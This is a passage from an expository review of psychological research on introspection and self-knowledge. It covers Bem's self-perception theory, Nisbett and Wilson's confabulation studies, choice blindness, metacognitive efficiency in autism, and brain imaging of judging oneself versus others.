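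The two views also differ over where mistakes should occur. On Nichols and Stich's version of the mixed view, people should make most of their mistakes about causes and past states, because they have to reason about those. Carruthers expects people to be wrong about their present judgements and decisions too, whenever the cues mislead them. A clear mistake about a present attitude, made by someone with time to attend to it, would favour Carruthers. Nichols and Stich could still say that the person's theory of mind had overruled a correct report from the monitoring mechanism. To make their view testable, they would have to say in advance when this happens.

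## How accurately adults explain their own choices

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which holds that adults often learn their own attitudes the way an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may say he supposes so, since he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer about him for the same reason. By "attitudes" Bem meant likes, dislikes and opinions, a narrower group than what philosophers call propositional attitudes.

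The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection notes that few people would say you had introspected if you learned you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror. On Bem's theory, much of what people call introspection is rather like this. In a 1972 restatement, he limited the theory to cases where a person's internal cues are weak or ambiguous, so a man with a severe toothache can know he is in pain without noticing that he is holding his jaw. This limit makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because a defender can explain away a failure by saying that the internal cues were strong.

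Bem's best-known evidence came from reworking an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students did some dull tasks and then accepted either one or twenty dollars to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. Those who got one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable. Festinger thought that lying for so little made them uncomfortable, and that they relieved the discomfort by changing their opinion. Bem described the experiment to other students and had them guess what a participant thought of the tasks. Their guesses followed the same pattern, although they had told no lie and had no discomfort to relieve. They could reason that a participant was more likely to mean his praise if he had been paid too little to give it just for the money.

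So inference from behaviour would be enough to produce the participants' ratings, but that doesn't show that they used it. Someone can say her train has gone because she checked the clock or because she watched it leave.

### Influences that people deny

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) applied Bem's comparison to the causes of behaviour. They argued that people explain a choice by inferring what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it, and then report the inferred cause as if they had observed it.

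In a study reported by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

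In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that this was probable. Even this was poor evidence of insight, because for some words far more students claimed to have been influenced than the pairs could have affected.

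People also reported influences that did not exist. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted that the description would have increased the impact on them too.

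Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They often chose badly, since most of the things they expected to have an effect had none. They also conceded that some customers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A customer's explanation could also be partly right. If she preferred the last pair because it felt softest after she had handled the others, both its position and its feel helped to cause her choice.

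### Comparing actors with observers

Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most careful test of the idea that people explain themselves as an outsider would. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts about the applicant: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was going to meet the participant. Each participant rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how each fact had affected each rating.

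Other women, the observers, never saw the file. They answered questions such as how much they would like somebody if they knew she was attractive. The experimenters measured each fact's actual effect by comparing the ratings of participants who had read it with those of participants who had not. They then calculated correlations, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship.

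| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathetic | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligent | .99 | .94 |
| Flexible | .77 | .11 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence but not their other ratings. Observers did equally well on intelligence, with a correlation of .98, and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson explained this by saying that everybody knows good grades are a reason to think someone intelligent, but few people know that we tend to like a person more when we expect to meet her.

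Participants who had read the file made the same mistakes as observers who hadn't, so both groups were probably relying on the same general beliefs about people. Shared correct answers would have been weaker evidence of this, because the two groups could have reached them in different ways. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which an accurate report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

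These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five facts. If we treat the five as a sample of all the things that might influence a judgement, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .91.

Averaging creates a larger problem. Suppose the spilled coffee makes Ann, who is clumsy herself, like the applicant more, and makes Bea like the applicant less by the same amount. Both women report this accurately. The average reported effect and the average actual effect are then both zero. An observer who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match both averages perfectly, even if she knows nothing about either woman. The experimenters also could not check Ann's report against the coffee's effect on her, because she had read only one version of the file.

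Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot access. They also said that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that the participants had access to what had influenced them. They suggested that researchers ask when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

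Peter White claimed to refute Bem as well as Nisbett and Wilson, arguing that people explain themselves more accurately when they remember more of the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence that they do.

More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and have mistaken reasoning and recollection for introspection. On this view, the position of the stockings caused the customer's deliberation to go as it did but was not a step in it. She might still have been aware of comparing one pair with another and settling on the last. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from the stocking experiment that introspection never works. It does less to defend the customer's explanation that she chose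 that pair for its quality, because the pairs were identical.

### The swapped photograph

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how research with actors and observers came to a halt. White himself had concluded by 1987 that further refinements would probably be pointless. One difficulty was that nobody knew what a genuine introspective report looked like, so nobody could say how a made-up one should differ. Johansson and Hall's group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to collect reports that had to be wrong in at least one respect.

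Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced a method for testing such explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs, and after some choices the experimenter immediately asked for their reasons. On certain trials, the experimenter first used a double-card conjuring trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, including those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

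In a study reported in 2006, 80 people looked at 15 pairs of faces for four seconds each and chose one face from each pair. They then explained six of their choices, but for three of these the experimenters had swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. When shown a face she had rejected, one participant said she had chosen it because she liked "big eyes", and another said the woman reminded her of a friend.

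After removing the detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones. They expected people to speak with less feeling, detail and certainty about a face they had not chosen. In 2005, independent raters had found no difference in any of these. This time the researchers counted different types of word and used a computer method that compares texts by how words occur together. They also encouraged half the participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed differences. They still found very few.

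The experiment shows that people can fluently and sincerely explain a choice they did not make, so a person's fluency is no evidence that she is remembering how she chose. People may also invent their reasons for choices they did make, but the similar wording of the two kinds of explanation is weak evidence for this. People say "nice eyes" about faces they like whether or not the eyes were the reason for the choice, so a true explanation and an invented one may read alike in a transcript.

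People may be easiest to fool when they hardly had a preference. *People confabulate with high confidence*, from 2021, tried to reconcile choice blindness with the evidence that people can often report what drives their decisions. As its full title states, people confabulate confidently when "weak internal variables" support their decisions. Bem placed a similar limit on his theory. A customer choosing between two similar jams may have no firm preference, and so may believe the label on the jar in her hand.

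People can also lose track of what they were trying to get. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had people use a mouse to choose a face on a screen. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces' positions, made the cursor drift, or did both, so that a person could end up on her preferred face in a place she had not aimed for. They conclude that people's intention to move to a certain place can override their monitoring of whether they got what they wanted. Some failures to notice a swap may therefore reflect how people check the results of their actions rather than how they know their preferences.

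### Explanations from a divided brain

Some of the most quoted confabulations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. When he pointed to related pictures, his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, but when the experimenters asked him to explain his choices, he said without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

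P.S. explained his left hand's actions as a bystander might have, and he did not seem to know that he was guessing. But after the surgery, the part of his brain that produced speech could not get the information it needed. An intact brain might have a direct route to that information and normally use it. Very few people have had this operation, and they had been seriously ill beforehand. Johansson and colleagues add that we recognise confabulation in clinical cases because it departs so plainly from the facts, and that we have no such contrast when an ordinary person gives an ordinary reason.

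### Reporting one's own decision weights

People have little basis for choosing between stockings or briefly seen faces, but someone looking for a flat can usually say whether its size or its kitchen matters more to her. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are right about what matters to them in such choices.

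Participants made 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size and the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had actually mattered.

People's choices can reveal how much weight they give each feature of a home. Suppose a man gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Home A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.415 to him, and home B is worth 0.405, so he should narrowly prefer A. If he weighted size and kitchen equally, he would clearly prefer B. A hundred choices would narrow down his weights fairly well, though a single choice reveals little.

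People also take shortcuts. They may decide on one attribute alone, weigh all the attributes they consider equally, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only about 40% of participants used the full calculation. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier research assumed everyone did, which may have made people look less self-aware than they were.

The researchers ran the experiment twice with homes and once with real films. In the film version, participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers then paid new participants to act as observers. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy.

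| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about .63 | Not tested | about .32 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly (about 17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

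So observers who saw the same choices did quite well, but not as well as the people who had made them. This passes the stricter test Nisbett and Wilson had set. It also avoids the problem of Ann and Bea, because the researchers compared each person's report with her own choices. The result surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of .44 on average, and only three predicted at least .80.

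The deciders may have known things about themselves that the observers didn't, such as which flats they had disliked before. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled the decider in age and background were no more accurate than other observers. But they accept that their results do not prove direct introspection. To test for it, they suggest changing how people choose in a way nobody would predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and seeing whether people can report the change.

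There is another possibility that this test might not exclude. A participant may have said "too small" to herself forty times, pictured the cramped bedroom and felt her heart sink. Her observer had none of this. On Carruthers's theory such words, pictures and feelings are exactly what people interpret, so he can expect the decider to do better without granting her direct access to anything. The result is bad for the claim that people know their reasons only as well as a well-informed spectator does. It leaves open how they come to know them better. An observer who also received a record of the decider's inner speech would be a fairer opponent. (Researchers have since adapted the task for language models.)

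The task also made self-knowledge easy in some ways. A table listed the attributes by name, people had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and they were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. They did not have to rate a home's position on the screen. Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to be accurate about influences that are noticeable and plausible, as size and traffic are, but not to be more accurate than an observer.

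A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less insight. After 471 people made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that had most influenced their choices, and about 11% would have done so by guessing. But Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately required a large number. With 27, the analysis may have picked the wrong attribute for some people who had named the right one.

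### From causes to attitudes

People who explain a choice can be wrong about its cause, about what attitude they now have, or about the content of that attitude. The customer who says she prefers the stockings on the right because of their quality is wrong about the cause, but she may still be right that she has a preference and that it is for the pair on the right. Similarly, a patient can know that his tooth hurts and be wrong about why.

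People's mistakes about what caused their choices therefore don't show that they are mistaken about their attitudes. Nichols and Stich expect people to be bad at explaining their choices, because they think this requires reasoning about mental states rather than detecting them. Someone who thinks we know our present attitudes directly can accept nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's demonstrations.

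Choice blindness bears more directly on whether people know their own attitudes. A participant who chose one face and now says she prefers the other seems to be wrong about which she prefers, but she may be correctly reporting a new preference. She saw the faces for a few seconds, may have liked them almost equally, and now has good reason to think she picked the one in front of her. In a follow-up published in 2014, the Lund group let people choose again between the same faces and found that the swap had shifted their choices towards the face they had first rejected, which suggests that some of them came to prefer it after mistakenly saying they did.

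Adults can also be badly wrong about attitudes they used to have. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who first recorded high-school students' views on busing children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who shared the same view, while a fourth student, working for the experimenters, argued the opposite side. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students recalled having opposed busing all along. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

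The students made much the same mistake as three-year-olds do with the crayon box. Nobody would say that teenagers lack the concept of a changed opinion, so misreporting a past attitude is not enough to show that someone lacks the concept. As with the children, the mistake also leaves open whether the students knew their current attitudes.

Carruthers accepts that errors about causes do not settle whether we know our own minds the way we know other minds. In *The Opacity of Mind* and earlier work, he argues that people in other experiments misreport the attitudes they have at the time. In some of these experiments, people nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test a pair of headphones. Afterwards, those who nodded report more confidence in the message. He thinks they interpret their own nodding as a sign of agreement, as they would interpret somebody else's.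 An opponent can reply that nodding makes people more confident, in which case their reports are true.

Carruthers's stronger case uses the kind of experiment Bem started from. People who freely write an essay against their own opinion tend to report afterwards that their view is now closer to the essay's. Carruthers points out that if the experimenter first gives them a chance to say that the issue is unimportant, or that they were not responsible for what they wrote, they tend to take it and then report their old opinion. If writing the essay had changed their minds, an intervening question should not change them back. He concludes that their minds had not changed, and that they report whatever makes them feel better about what they have done.

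That is a good argument against the idea that people are simply reporting an attitude they formed during the writing. But a person may make up her mind while answering. If the question prompts her to reconsider and she settles on a milder view, her report of that view is correct even though she did not hold it a minute earlier. An experimenter could rule this out only by measuring the attitude without asking about it.

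Stuart Valins and Alice Ray came close to showing that people can be wrong about a present feeling. They showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of snakes and played sounds that some participants took for their own heartbeats, which seemed to stay calm during the slides. These participants later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they did not report being less afraid. They were wrong about their fear if it had lessened, but right if they were just as afraid and more willing to put up with it. Nisbett and Wilson found the same gap between behaviour and report in most of the comparable studies they reviewed, and almost no correlation between the two in the few for which they could get figures. However, approaching a snake is a doubtful measure of fear, and the usual way to check it is to ask the person.

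## Tests for shared machinery in autism, dual tasks and the brain

Researchers have used reports of confidence to test whether people judge their own minds with the machinery they use on other minds, because these reports are easier to check than reports of a feeling such as fear. A report of fear is hard to check except by asking the person again. But if a participant says which of two patches has more dots, and then whether she is sure, an experimenter can count how often she is sure when she is right and when she is wrong.

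If people use one system to understand their own minds and other people's, damaging it or keeping it busy should make them worse at both. Autism may be a case of damage, because autistic people often have difficulty attributing mental states to others (mindreading). In anyone else, a second task that requires mindreading could keep the system busy. Theories that give self-knowledge a separate route allow a person to lose mindreading and keep self-knowledge. Goldman expected this in autistic people, as did Nichols and Stich.

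But people could do badly at both for other reasons. An autistic child might have two unrelated difficulties, or might find it hard to follow the instructions for either test. If mindreading depends on self-knowledge, a fault in self-knowledge would impair mindreading too. And a second task might interfere with a judgement of confidence just because it takes attention, whether or not it involves thinking about anyone's mind.

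### How well confidence tracks correctness

Suppose Ann and Ben each make 100 judgements about dots, get 70 right and say "sure" 60 times. Ann says it after 47 of her 70 right answers and 13 of her 30 wrong ones. Ben says it after 42 of his right answers and 18 of his wrong ones, or 60% of each. They are equally good at the task and equally confident, but only Ann is more likely to say "sure" when she is right than when she is wrong.

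Psychologists measure this difference as metacognitive efficiency. They write d′ ("d-prime") for how well a person tells the two patches apart. They then calculate meta-d′, the d′ that would produce her pattern of confidence if she based her confidence on exactly the information behind her choices. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. Ann's efficiency is about 1 and Ben's is 0. A person can score above 1 if she learns something after choosing, such as that she pressed the wrong key, and below 0 if she tends to be surer of her wrong answers than of her right ones.

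They divide by d′ because people who find a task easy usually find it easier to spot their mistakes too. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) call the ratio the gold standard but list several weaknesses. People who generally give high ratings can get inflated scores. So can people whose trials vary in difficulty, because they can be more confident whenever the patches look very different.

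The division also causes trouble when d′ is close to zero. Someone who can barely do the task may get a ratio of 10 or −10, and a few such people can dominate the average of a small group.

### Autistic children who were asked if they were sure

In their first experiment, Nicholson and colleagues tested 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 others of similar age and IQ. The participants were about 13 on average. On each of 60 trials, they saw two patches and had three seconds to click on the one with more pixels or, in another version, the one that was a lighter blue. A screen then asked "Are you confident?" They won 30 points for a right answer followed by "yes" and 10 for a right answer followed by "no", and lost the same amounts for wrong answers.

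The children also did a gambling task with the same points, but with no question about confidence. After choosing a patch, they clicked either a triangle for the large win or loss or a circle for the small one.

The gambling task came from research on monkeys. Some psychologists think that monkeys that bet more after good choices must be monitoring their own certainty, even though monkeys apparently cannot attribute such states to one another. If so, self-knowledge can exist without mindreading. Nicholson and colleagues suspected instead that an easy choice may simply feel good, which may make a large bet attractive. A monkey or a child could then bet well without representing its own mind.

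The autistic children told the patches apart as well as the other group did. When asked about their confidence, they had an average efficiency of 0.51, significantly lower than the other group's 1.45. On the gambling task, the autistic children's average was higher (1.04 against 0.60), but the difference was not significant. Nicholson and colleagues had predicted this pattern, on the view that people use one system to understand their own minds and those of others, and that gambling does not need it.

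The claim that autism affects one task and not the other requires the gap between the groups to differ between the tasks. The p-value for that interaction was .05 as printed and about .051 when calculated from the test statistic, just short of the usual threshold. The interaction also depends partly on the comparison children's odd gambling scores, which varied enormously. In meta-d′, before the division, the autistic children scored lower on both tasks, with 0.88 against 1.36 when asked about confidence and 0.91 against 1.03 when gambling. In a rough test on these averages, the gap on the confidence task is still significant. There is no clear evidence that it is larger than the gap on the gambling task, unless children who did well on one task also tended to do well on the other. Their efficiency scores, at least, were unrelated across the two tasks.

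All the children did the gambling task first, so that they wouldn't carry over the idea of judging their own confidence. That was sensible, but it means tiredness or boredom could have affected only the confidence task, and the result would look the same if autistic children tired sooner.

Nicholson and colleagues also tested whether the children's efficiency on the confidence task was related to their mindreading. In one mindreading test, children looked at a photograph of a person's eyes and chose a word for what the person was thinking or feeling. In the other, they described films of two moving triangles, and scored well if they said the triangles were, for example, deceiving or coaxing each other rather than just moving. Efficiency was unrelated to scores on the eyes test. Its correlation with scores on the triangles test was .24, which is significant only on a one-tailed test (one that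 looks for an effect only in the predicted direction).

Even that correlation overstates the link between the abilities, because it combines the two groups. The autistic children scored lower on both measures, and this difference alone would produce a correlation of about .16, even if better mindreaders within each group were no better at judging themselves.

### Judging a voice while judging oneself

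The second experiment was designed to make mindreading temporarily difficult for 160 students, mostly women. Each did either the gambling task or the confidence task, for real money. Half of them also listened through headphones to short phrases spoken by actors. After each phrase, they heard two words and had to repeat the one that described the speaker's state of mind. For example, after "That's not what I was told", they had to choose "uneasy" rather than "provoked".

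Listening for states of mind lowered the students' efficiency on the confidence task from an average of 1.52 to 0.02, and this time the difference between the tasks was significant. It did not make them worse at telling the patches apart or affect their gambling.

This result answers the suggestion that autistic people have two separate problems, since the students presumably had neither. It does not rule out the view that self-knowledge comes first, because the two tasks would also compete if the students had to use self-knowledge to understand the speakers. Nicholson and colleagues accept this, and reject only the version of that view whose defenders expected autistic people to have normal self-knowledge.

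A bigger worry is that any second task might have done the same. So in a third experiment, two new groups of 31 people did the confidence task while judging whether each speaker was a man or a woman. One group heard the same phrases as before. In case people could not help noticing how the actors felt, the other group heard phrases with the words in reverse order ("home at helps never he"), spoken in a neutral voice. Neither group's efficiency was significantly lower than that of the students who had done the confidence task alone, and both did better than those who had judged states of mind.

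| Second task | d′ | meta-d′ | Average of individual ratios (standard deviation) | Average meta-d′ divided by average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.52 (2.20) | 1.34 |
| Judge the speaker's state of mind | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.02 (3.98) | 0.89 |
| Judge the speaker's sex, normal phrases | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.02 (1.06) | 0.93 |
| Judge the speaker's sex, reversed phrases | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.73 (2.36) | 1.23 |

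The table gives a less favourable picture than the published tests, which used the individual ratios. People who judged states of mind kept some insight into their own accuracy, since their meta-d′ was 1.13, well above zero. A few people with extreme ratios must therefore have pulled the group's average ratio down to 0.02, which would otherwise suggest that the group had lost all insight. All four groups were about equally good at the perceptual task, so meta-d′ can be compared directly, with little need to divide it by d′.

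On that comparison, the first conclusion still holds, since judging states of mind made people worse at judging their own answers. The second holds less well, because people who judged only the speaker's sex, from the same phrases, had practically the same meta-d′ as those who judged the speaker's state of mind. Perhaps they took in the actors' feelings without trying to, the possibility that led Nicholson and colleagues to add the reversed phrases. People who heard the reversed phrases did somewhat better, but still not as well as people with no second task. One would also expect this order if listening to speech simply takes attention, and meaningful, expressive speech takes more of it.

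Nicholson and colleagues also mention that choosing between two new words each time is probably harder than repeatedly saying "male" or "female". A better control would be a second task about something other than minds, such as matching each sound to one of two unfamiliar musical instruments, hard enough that people make about as many errors as they do with states of mind.

### Where autistic people judge themselves accurately

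Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, tested 21 autistic adults and 20 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants judged which of two pictures had more dots, or which of two lines was longer, and then bet up to five pennies on their answer. The study measured the accuracy of the bets as the correlation (gamma) between how much people bet and whether they were right. It averaged .37 in the autistic group and .44 in the other, a difference that was not significant.

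The autistic adults scored lower than the comparison group on a test of understanding other people that used scenes from a film. They therefore seem to have had difficulty with mindreading but not with judging their own answers, as theories that propose a separate route to self-knowledge predict. But each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

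The autistic adults did take longer to place their bets, averaging 2.09 seconds compared with 1.83 for the comparison group, although they judged the pictures about as quickly. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the autistic adults reached accurate bets by deliberate reasoning, whereas the others relied on a quicker, intuitive process. In the comparison group, people who did better on the film test placed their bets much faster. The autistic group showed no such relation, which fits the idea that the two groups used different processes.

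The idea of compensation is plausible, but it lets the one-system view explain nearly any result. Proponents can attribute poor self-judgment in autistic people to an impaired shared system and good self-judgment to compensation. Carpenter and colleagues did draw a testable prediction from the idea, that autistic children should bet less accurately than other children because they have had less time to learn such strategies. A year later, Nicholson and colleagues found that autistic children gambled as accurately as others, and concluded that gambling does not measure self-knowledge.

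Choosing an amount to bet may encourage people to think more about how sure they are than choosing between a triangle and a circle does. But defenders of one system have to decide whether betting requires self-knowledge. If it doesn't, the accuracy of the autistic adults isn't evidence against their view, and the slowness of the bets doesn't support it either.

The correlations between mindreading and self-judgement are also inconsistent. In an earlier experiment with 39 students, Carpenter and colleagues found that those with more autistic traits bet less accurately, but better mindreaders did not bet more accurately. Students who did well on the eyes test bet faster, but those who did well on the moving triangles test did not. Nicholson and colleagues found that self-judgement was linked to scores on the triangles test but not the eyes test. Katyal and Fleming cite a 2022 study by Embon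 and colleagues that found no relation between autistic traits and how well people judge their own visual decisions.

Other tests of autistic people's self-knowledge have found no deficit. Grainger, Williams and Lind (2016) found in *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* that autistic adults and adolescents judged with typical accuracy whether they had learned pairs of words. In *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, people answered questions as eyewitnesses. Autistic participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, by about as much as other participants were.

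Age may explain some of the disagreement. Carpenter and colleagues report that four of five earlier studies of autistic children found their confidence less accurate than other children's, while most of the studies of adults found no difference. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, which reviews some of the same evidence, concludes that the results may depend on the measure and the task as well as on age. It cites a study by Cooper and colleagues in which autistic adults were less accurate at judging their memory of whether they had seen something or only imagined it.

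That pattern is hard to explain with any simple theory. If autism damages a single system for representing minds, self-knowledge should be impaired on every task, though perhaps too slightly to detect on easy ones. If self-knowledge depends on a separate mechanism that autism leaves intact, autistic children should not have the difficulties that most studies report.

Confidence is also a rather special mental state, whereas the debate began with belief. David Williams and Francesca Happé studied how children with and without autism attribute false beliefs to themselves. The title of their 2009 paper, *What did I say? Versus what did I think?*, refers to a problem with using the Smarties task to study this. A child who is asked what she thought can answer correctly by repeating what she said earlier, without understanding that she had a false belief.

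Typical three-year-olds seem unable to take this short cut, since those who misreport what they thought also misreport what they said. An older autistic child with a good memory for words might well manage it. She might then answer correctly about herself but wrongly about a friend, who has said nothing, and so appear to know her own mind better than she does. A fairer test would have the child act on her belief without stating it, for example by going to the tube when she wants a sweet.

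In the same year Williams, Sophie Lind and Happé published a reply to Carruthers, *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*. If they are right, autistic people show the reverse of the pattern that Goldman, and Nichols and Stich, expected. Defenders of a single system could still attribute the difference to an input that the system uses only for oneself, such as inner speech, but without separate evidence this would be one more way to make their theory fit any result.

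### Schizophrenia and the opposite pattern

Nichols and Stich look for people with schizophrenia who have lost the mechanism that monitors their own thoughts but can still understand other people. Such a person would count against both the one-system theory and the theory that self-knowledge comes first.

Schizophrenia does not seem to be a clear example, given the general evidence. Motut, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Link between metacognition and social cognition in schizophrenia*, reviewed studies of 1,036 patients and pooled the results of 12 reports. They describe mindreading as the most impaired part of patients' social understanding. They note that studies disagree about whether patients' metacognition is impaired, with some finding no significant difference from people without psychiatric problems.

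On average, patients with better metacognition also had better social understanding (r = .28). This correlation may not reflect a shared system, because most of the studies measured metacognition with a scale on which an interviewer rates several abilities, including understanding other people's minds. Studies that used the total score were therefore partly correlating mindreading with itself. Memory, attention and general severity of illness could also affect both scores.

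A correlation across patients is a poor way to find people who have kept only one of the two abilities, self-knowledge or mindreading. Nichols and Stich's claim concerned patients with particular symptoms, such as believing that their own thoughts are someone else's. To test it, researchers would have to select those patients and give them matched tests of both abilities.

### Overlap in brain scans

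Vaccaro and Fleming (2018), in *Thinking about thinking*, looked for brain areas that are active both when people think about their own minds and when they think about other minds. They combined 47 imaging studies of how people judge their own decisions and memories, then compared the result with a map, compiled automatically from the published literature, of areas associated with thinking about other minds. The two maps overlapped in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies along the midline at the front of the brain. This overlap alone does not show that these parts do the same work in both cases.

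Vaccaro and Fleming suggest that these areas may support people's thoughts about thoughts, whether their own or other people's. But the overlap was small. Mattes and Soutschek (2025) point out in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* that in the upper part of this region, judging oneself was linked more to areas further back and thinking about others more to areas further forward.

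Most of the 47 studies also looked at which brain areas became more or less active as people grew more confident. Only 11 looked at how well people's confidence tracked whether they were right, and their combined results were inconclusive. So the overlap has more to do with how sure people feel than with how well they know when they are right. The experiments on autism measured the latter.

Even a large overlap would not establish a single process. The smallest unit in a typical scan is a cube a few millimetres across, containing a great many neurons. One set of cells in it could respond when Mara doubts her own answer and another when she thinks that Tom doubts his. Pooling studies blurs the picture further, because it averages over different people doing different tasks. The area might also do something that both tasks need but that has nothing special to do with minds, such as weighing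 up an uncertain outcome. (Two firms can share a post room without being in the same business.)

Differences in activity are just as hard to interpret. On Carruthers's theory, one system judges both our own minds and other people's, but from partly different evidence. Someone judging her own memory searches it, but when judging a friend's memory she may think about what the friend is like. Separate brain areas would then be active even if a shared system drew the final conclusion. To test for a shared system with scans, researchers need tasks that differ only in whose mind is being judged.

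### Judging oneself and another person on the same task

Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, tried to match the tasks in this way. Thirty-four students in China studied 30 pairs of words. They then saw the first word of each pair and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to remember the second, and how likely a person they had named beforehand was to remember it. Meanwhile, sensors on the scalp used near-infrared light to measure changes in the blood's oxygen level.

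When the students judged the other person, several frontal areas were more active, as was the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that researchers often link to mindreading. When they judged themselves, the right fusiform gyrus was more active. Li and colleagues connect this area with retrieving memories, and they conclude that the two abilities depend on separate systems.

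The result shows that the students did something different in the two conditions, but the difference may simply have been that they tried to remember the word. A student can test herself before rating her own chances, but her success or failure is a much less direct guide to a friend's. The light also reaches only the surface of the brain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could not detect activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, where Vaccaro and Fleming found the overlap. Activity assigned to the fusiform gyrus calls for caution too, because the gyrus is on the underside of the brain.

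The students were slightly more confident about the other person than about themselves. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that the two abilities differ, but it shows only that one set of ratings was higher. A student could reason the same way about both people and still rate the other person higher because she thinks that person has a better memory.

Jiang, Wang and Wan (2022), in *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, added a third case, the past self. People in a scanner judged how uncertain they were about a decision they had just made, and estimated the uncertainty behind other people's decisions and their own earlier ones. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, another midline area, tracked uncertainty about present decisions but was not active when people thought about their past ones. Judging the past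 self did involve two other areas that researchers associate with metacognition, so it was not entirely like judging a stranger.

This adds to the doubt about whether children's mistakes about their past beliefs show how they know their present ones, though the comparison is loose because the adults were judging uncertainty rather than belief. In *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain*, a short commentary on new research of this kind, Suzuki (2022) writes that the research points to distinct medial prefrontal areas for judging oneself and for judging others.

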